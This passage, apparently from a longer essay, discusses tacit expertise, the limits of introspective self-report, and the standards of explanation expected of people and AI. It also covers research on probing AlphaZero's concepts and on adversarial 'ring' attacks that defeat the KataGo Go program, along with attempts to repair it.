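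Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, also tried to find out what the remembered patterns were. They had a master, a weaker player and a novice copy a position that stayed in view, and rebuild another from memory after seeing it for five seconds. The researchers treated a glance at the board in the first task, or a long pause in the second, as the boundary between one group of pieces and the next, and called each group a chunk. This method doesn't require the players to know what their chunks are. But the study had only one player at each level, and the master was out of practice.

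Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random positions. A meta-analysis, *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, reports a similar advantage outside chess. The chess result is hard to explain with theories in which experts see a position as a single whole, since a random position has no overall structure. Chunks can explain it, because someone who knows many small patterns will sometimes find one by chance. In *Memory for the Meaningless*, Gobet shows that a computer model of chess memory built on chunks reproduces the effect. Pattern recognition also seems to begin early. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which even beginners processed real positions differently from random ones.

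### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked. When they compared their views, they were surprised by how much they agreed. Both accept Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. It follows that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

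Chick sexing meets both conditions. The anatomy differs reliably between the sexes, and a professional sees about a million chicks a year. If sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open on the spot to check its sex organs. Their pay also gave them a reason to notice mistakes. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost 80 cents on every 100 birds.

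Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Someone who predicts that a government will fall within ten years may wait a decade to learn whether they were right, and can then blame a wrong forecast on an unlucky event. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent many years collecting experts' long-term forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task itself is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

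Quick feedback doesn't help if it is misleading. A doctor in the early twentieth century was known for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted. The outcomes he saw, like the asthma patients' survival in the pneumonia records, resulted partly from how the hospital had treated the patients.

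Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when the information is poor. A skilled intuition and a baseless one can therefore feel the same. Someone skilled at one task may also carry that confidence over to another, as when an auditor who is good at checking accounts judges whether a client is committing fraud.

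The two conditions show whether a profession could have developed skilled intuition, but not whether a particular member has it. Where a record of results exists, it is better evidence, and it often shows simple formulas outperforming experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in 63 and lost in only 8. They think formulas do best where the cues are weak, because a formula applies even a weak cue consistently.

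### Skill not yet described and skill that cannot be

When experts can't explain a skill, it may be that nobody has described it yet, or that no description is possible. Kahneman and Klein hold that the cues behind a skilled intuition must be "specifiable, at least in principle", even if the expert doesn't know them. This follows from their theory of intuition, so it isn't independent evidence that the cues can be described. The chick experiment does provide such evidence, as does a study of nurses who cared for newborn babies and could spot dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and drew out a set of signs. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings,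 and the researchers turned them into a training course.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that person's judgements from 11 scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because people judge the same case differently on different days. A short formula can therefore capture most of what is useful in a professional's judgement, but it may not explain how the clinician reached that judgement, since people can reach similar answers in different ways.

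Experts may be relying on separate cues even when they say, as they often do, that they see the whole thing at once. Horsey's evidence for this comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance, but when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often wrongly accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been converting letters into sounds without noticing.

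In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue, by contrast, that good human judgement responds to features of a situation that no set of rules could capture. If anyone could codify this ability, they argue, someone would probably have built it into a machine. But a skill that nobody has described may still be describable. The same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about the nurses before researchers interviewed them. Wood and Rebera's argument is stronger for their main example, a soldier deciding whether to attack a lawful target. Researchers can check a rule for sexing chicks against the chicks' actual sex, but people may never agree on which of the soldier's decisions were right, so any description of that judgement is harder to test.

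The evidence suggests that perceptual skills with checkable answers can be described, but the descriptions so far are partial, and a full one might be too long to use. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Even if researchers listed them all, nobody could hold the list in mind, and a player would still need years of practice to recognise the patterns at a glance.

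## How well people report their own reasons

Chick sexers often admit that they don't know how they decide, but most people readily answer when asked why they took a job or bought a coat. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such answers are often guesses. Polanyi had said that people know more than they can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They doubted that people explain their choices by introspection, which means reporting their own mental states through access that outside observers lack.

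### Choosing between identical stockings

In what they presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. The researchers found the effect by accident, after trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

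In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these reasons may have been true, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would probably have given it without the hint.

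Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging what could plausibly have caused them, using ideas common in their culture. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have worked out why people generally enjoy parties and checked that her enemies weren't present. If so, an outsider with the same ideas should give the same explanation.

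Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by asking women to read a job application. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not read the application predicted how such facts would affect people. The researchers measured each fact's actual effect by comparing the average ratings of participants who had read it with those of participants who had not.

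| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were slightly more accurate, correlating at 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other qualities, the participants' reports were largely unrelated to the actual effects but resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

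That is a reasonable standard, but this experiment was a weak test of it. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, and averages can hide accurate individual reports. If the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and everyone reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be close to zero. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

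Nisbett and Wilson admitted they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate.

### Split brains and swapped photographs

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. When such a patient looks straight ahead, each half sees only the opposite side of the scene, and in most people only the left half controls speech. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw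 went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The half of his brain that produced this answer had seen only the claw and the two pictures he pointed to, not the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", a system that fits whatever the person does into a sensible story. Confabulation is psychologists' term for a false post-hoc rationalisation that the speaker believes.

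The experimenters could be confident that the explanation was false because they had supplied the real cause themselves. But few people have had this operation, and it prevented the speaking half of the brain from learning the cause in the usual way. The case of P.S. shows that someone can invent a reason without feeling that he is guessing, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports something similar in ordinary people. Experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

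Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that people claimed in later interviews to have noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. Unlimited time to choose raised the rate somewhat, but swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. NEJM Clinician, a news service for doctors, connected the results with Gazzaniga's interpreter.

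Some participants praised features that only the face in their hand had, so those features could not have caused their original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in their hand looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest, so a listener could not have used any of these qualities to tell a false explanation from a true one.

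Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. They concluded that ordinary people can confabulate reasons for a choice, but they drew no conclusion about the mechanism. They mentioned the possibility that confabulation is the norm only as a "radical reading" of the results, and the experiment does not establish it. A participant may have described what she liked about the face in front of her, which without a swap would be the face she had chosen. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but no longer pursued.

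### What people can notice as they decide

Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in her head may think "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". If she says these numbers aloud as she goes, she is reporting steps that led to her answer. But if asked how she remembered her mother's maiden name, she can only say that it came to her, because she was not aware of any steps.

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to at the time. Reports made during a task are therefore more reliable than later ones, which also depend on memory. People have to guess when asked about something they never paid attention to, and Ericsson and Simon blamed such questions for many of the inaccurate reports other researchers had found. They also noted that practice makes a task automatic and leaves fewer steps to report, which is consistent with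 some experts being unable to explain their skills.

They did not recommend taking every report at face value. Someone who says "yes" when asked whether she broke a problem into smaller ones may only be agreeing with the questioner. If she names the smaller problems, and they fit the other evidence of how she worked, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembers solving them.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) argues that shoppers in the stockings experiment were asked about the wrong thing. They usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new pair seemed no worse, they would always end up choosing the right-most pair, because the pairs were identical. They would then be correct to say that they had judged by quality and to deny that position had influenced them.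 Similarly, if a woman views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, the day of the week has not unconsciously influenced her choice.

This explanation weakens the usual reading of the experiment, but it does not make the shoppers' reports fully accurate. No shopper is known to have described the rule, and one who said that her pair was better made was wrong about the stockings. The rule also can't fully explain the choices, because it would have led everyone to the right-most pair. But since the pairs were identical, the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one, so we can learn little from their mistakes about how well people report a reason when they have one.

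Newell and Shanks also cited later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. They found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision-making they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that research had not established an intelligent unconscious mind, but warned against concluding that unconscious influences do not exist. Wilson had meanwhile conceded that the claims of 1977 went too far, but he and Dunn still held in *Self-Knowledge* that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

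*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by distinguishing a decision process from its psychological causes. It argues that sceptics have tested whether people know the causes, when introspection is supposed to reveal only the process. Even if that is right, someone who has been refused a job wants to know what caused the refusal, and the recruiter's sincere description of how the decision felt may not tell her.

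### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested people's reports of how they made choices. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute.

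The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. In the simplest model, a person's score for each option is a weighted sum, like the courier unit's estimate:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here V is the option's value, each x describes one attribute of the option, and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. Someone who keeps choosing the quieter home even when it is smaller must give more weight to quiet than to size. With 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that best predict what the person chose. The researchers also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. Only 40% of these participants used the full sum, though earlier studies had assumed that everyone did.

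| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who correctly reported their whole method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People therefore knew a good deal about what had mattered to them, although most did not describe their whole method correctly. The correlation for homes was high partly because some people had used only one attribute and just had to name it, but the correlation remained high without them.

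To find out whether this accuracy required introspection, Morris and colleagues used a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices, and paid the observer according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights and method. The participants had received no such bonus, yet their average correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, but it isn't conclusive, because people may have theories about themselves that observers lack. For example, someone from Manhattan might guess that she cares unusually little about a home's size without having noticed this while choosing.

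Accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate. A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. Its 471 participants each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and only 12.9% identified the attribute that had mattered most, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

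The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. People's reports are most accurate when they considered the relevant factors while deciding, the options really differed, and someone asks about those specific factors soon afterwards. Reports are less accurate when the influence was something people did not notice or would not think of as a reason. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, but their participants insisted that the others had made no difference.

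People's general statements about their preferences can also be misleading. In a speed-dating study, men typically said looks were crucial to them, and women said earning potential was, but these statements did not predict whom they chose.

### Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

If people can't reliably explain their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines, as the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019. A judge or recruiter often relies on hunches and may be wrong about her own motives, yet we usually accept the reasons she gives. They argued that an automated system should likewise give the kind of reasons people give, and that these should predict its decisions about as well as a person's reasons predict hers, but that it need not fully explain its internal calculations.

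The behavioural scientist Nick Chater raises a similar objection to demands for transparent AI. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argued that people improvise their reasons when someone asks, rather than looking them up in a hidden store of beliefs and motives. If he is right, anyone who demands that machines reveal their true reasons is asking for something people cannot provide either.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that people sometimes give false reasons with complete confidence, so a recruiter's explanation does not prove why she rejected someone. But participants in Morris and colleagues' study often knew what had mattered to them, so the evidence does not show that people are as opaque as a large neural network.

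Even if people and machines were equally opaque, we could ask more of people instead of less of machines. Courts already require judges to publish their reasons and allow appeals, partly because a judge's confidence is not enough. A double standard could still harm patients, though not the program, which has no interest in being treated fairly. If a hospital rejects an accurate program for being opaque and relies instead on a less accurate doctor who is just as opaque, patients get less accurate diagnoses. This harm is the strongest part of the argument against the double standard, but it depends on evidence that the program is more accurate.

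### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Uwe Peters replies that the reasons a person gives can affect what she does next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as she said she did. Even if her statement was false about the first decision, it becomes a better guide to later ones.

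Some choice-blindness experiments support this reply. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to choose the face they had wrongly defended over the one they had first preferred. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had answered a survey of political opinions, and many accepted the false answer as their own. The change in their opinions was still detectable a week later, especially in those who had given reasons for the false answer.

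Peters contrasts this with using a separate program, such as LIME, to explain an opaque model's decisions. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. Giving that explanation does not make the model start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer finds and corrects the error.

This shows why a person's stated reason can be worth having even if it was not the real one when they gave it, but it does not help an applicant who was already rejected for a different reason. People in the experiments also adopted opinions that the researchers had falsely attributed to them, so the tendency that makes people consistent also makes them easy to manipulate.

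Peters also argues that the reasons people give must be fairly reliable, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But inconsistency can be hard to see. A recruiter might reject inexperienced women but overlook inexperience in men, and nobody would notice without comparing many applications. The argument works best where other people regularly review decisions, as in courts and hospitals. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's.

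He also points out that an expert's intuition may have begun as conscious reasoning. A doctor may learn the reasons for a treatment in medical school, forget them, and later still recognise at once that a patient needs it. Her hunch then has sound reasons behind it. This argument does not cover every human skill, since chick sexers learned mainly by practising on live birds.

### Familiar failings and repeated errors

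We know from long experience that people get tired, favour their friends and protect their reputations, and we have built safeguards against these failings. A judge must step aside from a case involving her brother, and a lawyer can cross-examine a witness about a grudge. A learned system can make errors we would not think to check for in a human expert, such as recognising a wolf by the snow in the picture. This is a good reason to investigate a new kind of system more closely than a new employee, at least until we know its typical errors equally well.

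Experience is an imperfect guide to people, too. In interviews after the photograph experiment, 84% said they would have noticed a swap, although most participants had missed the swaps. Recruiters may also be unaware of their own prejudices, and even a familiar type of error can go uncorrected for a long time.

The number of decisions also matters. Suppose 1,000 loan officers each judge 1,000 applications, and 50 of the officers undervalue income from part-time work. Their prejudice affects only the applicants with part-time income among the 50,000 they judge, and anyone they refuse can try another officer. If one model with the same fault judges all one million applications, it affects every applicant with part-time income. If several banks use that model, applicants it refuses may have nowhere else to apply.

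Using a single model also makes the fault easier to find and correct. An investigator can run the model on thousands of applications, changing only the type of income, and see whether the decisions change. Nobody can return a loan officer to the same state of mind and show her the same application with one line altered. If investigating the model costs £1 million and it handles a million applications, the cost is £1 per application, far less than questioning each loan officer about every decision. It is therefore fair to hold the model to a higher standard, since its errors can affect more people and investigators have better ways to find them.

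## Go and chess programs that play better than anyone can explain

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth row from the edge. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, commentators at first thought this was a mistake, because players had long avoided such placements at that stage of a game. A stone on the third or fourth row helps to fence off territory along the edge, while one on the fifth usually leaves too much of it to the opponent. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one.

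### One chance in ten thousand

Fan Hui, a professional Go player, said in remarks published by Google Arts & Culture that the move went "against all conventional teaching". He added that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it.

AlphaGo had two kinds of neural network, which Google DeepMind describes as a policy network that selects moves and a value network that predicts the winner. The developers first trained the program on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. The one-in-ten-thousand figure came from a policy network that had learned to predict experts' moves, so it estimates how likely a person was to play the move. That explains why the commentators were surprised, but not why the move was good, since the figure for a terrible move would be just as low.

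AlphaGo chose the move by combining its networks with a search through possible continuations. Each pass of the search starts from the current position, follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, and estimates who would win from there. In AlphaGo the estimate came partly from the value network and partly from playing the game out quickly to the end. The program then adds the result to the running average for every move along the line. To decide which move to follow next, it gives each one a score:

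score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate so far for lines that begin with the move, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of passes made from this position, n is the number of those passes that followed this move, and c is a constant, here 1. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high P, but it shrinks as n grows.

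In an invented example, the program has made 10,000 passes. A familiar move has a P of 0.4, has had 8,000 passes and averages 0.52. Its score is 0.52 + 0.4 × 100 / 8,001, or about 0.525. A strange move has a P of 0.0001 and has had one pass, with a value of 0.60. Its score is 0.60 + 0.0001 × 100 / 2, or 0.605, so the next pass follows the strange move. If its average stays near 0.60, it will get most of the later passes, and the program will play it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that Move 37 likewise must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability.

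People can follow the search, because programmers wrote its rules and the program can print any line it examined. But a network assigns a number, such as 0.60, to the position at the end of each line, and nobody can say which features of the position produced that number. The networks also account for much of the program's skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo, a later Go program of the same general design, plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players with its search switched off.

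### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, started with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether its network had nevertheless learned to represent the ideas that human players use. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

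They used probes, which are small models that try to predict a chess concept from the activity inside the network. One simple concept is whether the player to move still has both bishops, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. They recorded the activity of one layer of the network for up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a weighted sum of that activity, like the courier unit's, to the concept. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If a probe does well on a trained network but badly on the raw board or an untrained network, training has put that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

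McGrath and colleagues used probes to test for 116 concepts of their own and for parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They tested every layer of the network, using versions saved at different points over a million training steps. The probes predicted many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. For many, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly.

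The researchers also looked at which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total worth of a player's pieces, mattered early in training, and king safety and piece mobility became important later. By about 128,000 training steps, the network's estimates implied relative piece values close to those beginners learn from books.

Kramnik's assessment agreed with this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version at 16,000 steps lost all 100 games against the version at 32,000, which he attributed to its crude grasp of piece values. He thought the later versions got better at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

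A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. A likely example from the study is imbalance, a Stockfish concept. Probes could predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the final layer before the network's outputs, and imbalance contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's estimates. Probes can also test only for concepts that someone has defined. Their accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 blocks of layers, so the later blocks may be choosing moves or computing things that have no human name. When the researchers looked for patterns there without naming them in advance, they could not explain most of what they found.

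An explanation of one trained network may not apply to another. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as high a probability. Many experts now consider the two moves equally good.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

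Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They began with positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. For each, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfies

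v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If such a list exists, the weighted sum measures something that the preferred line has more of at every step. A reversed version of the condition finds things that the preferred line avoids. Schut and colleagues call the list a concept, and they treat other positions where it also separates good lines from bad ones as examples of that concept.

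Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them, first by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns of activity from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

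Finally, the researchers tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

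| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster solved none of four before studying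 it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because only four players took part. They also note that studying the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The researchers could have tested this with a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, but they made that comparison with the student network and not with the grandmasters.

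If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples with the right answers attached, as chick sexers learn their trade. The researchers can explain a single puzzle move by move, but they admit that it is hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Whatever the grandmasters learned from the machine therefore remains largely tacit. Chess masters already know tens of thousands of patterns that they could not list, and these experiments may have added a few more.

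### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go professionals have learned from programs on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. After such programs appeared, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had recorded before.

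Memorising the programs' favourite sequences could not fully account for players' better decisions and was unlikely to explain the increase in novelty, according to Scientific American's report on the study. After 2016 and 2017, new moves contributed more to the quality of play, on average, than known ones did, according to the same report.

Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have improved" human decisions, because they compared play before and after a date, and other things also changed over those years. Their measure also favours players who study with programs, since it rewards agreement with a program. The measure is still sensible because these programs beat the best humans, and it would mislead only in positions that the judging program gets wrong.

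### Weak play that beats KataGo

Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo was an early sign that strong Go programs misplay some positions. His surprising 78th move exposed a weakness in AlphaGo's play. According to Wikipedia's article on the program, a member of the DeepMind team later said they had patched it. Lee found the weakness by playing superbly, but a player who would lose to an ordinary amateur could exploit the one that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

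The researchers found it by training a second program, the attacker, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not see the weights. It learned only from its own moves in these games, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first successful method got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on a scoring technicality. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new attacker exposed a more serious weakness.

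In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and rescue the ring in time. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere, and for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

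The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps, but it uses the same network to judge the positions at the end of each line.

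One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way.

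### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with threatened rings to start a small share of its training games. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

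Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a newer network that had gone through more of this training, and tried two other repairs. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the repaired KataGo. In the second, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might therefore learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the vision transformer program plays at the level of top humans when it has enough search.

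| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any ring training | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all use rings, though the rings have different shapes and different stones inside. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to handle one may fail against another. Another attacker, which didn't use a ring, beat a network from December 2023 in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well as KataGo searched more.

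The repairs did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, and one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually fix the weakness, but none of the three repairs had held against new attackers when they revised the paper in January 2025.

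### What a superb record missed

Amateurs and professionals had played against KataGo and used it to analyse their own games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. KataGo had also played an enormous number of training games against itself. But in all these games both sides were trying to play good Go, and a good player has little reason to steer the game towards a threatened ring. KataGo's record was therefore accurate for opponents who were trying to play well, but it gave no information about an opponent whose moves were generally bad but chosen to exploit KataGo.

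Testing a program against trained attackers makes its record more informative, but each repaired version of KataGo soon had an excellent record against the attackers it had already played. Training a new attacker to beat it then took only a fraction of the computing power used to train the program, 26% for the nine-round version. A low failure rate against known attacks is therefore weak evidence about the next attack, unless testers keep training new attackers and these keep failing.

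Looking inside the network gave no advance warning either, since Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activity only after they had found the weakness. They compared two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring, and found that a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently. Training on ring positions changed the activity of the same parts, so they are probably involved in the error, but nobody has yet explained how they produce it. The transformer's losses count against the developer's theory that the type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only an opponent with the same weaknesses.

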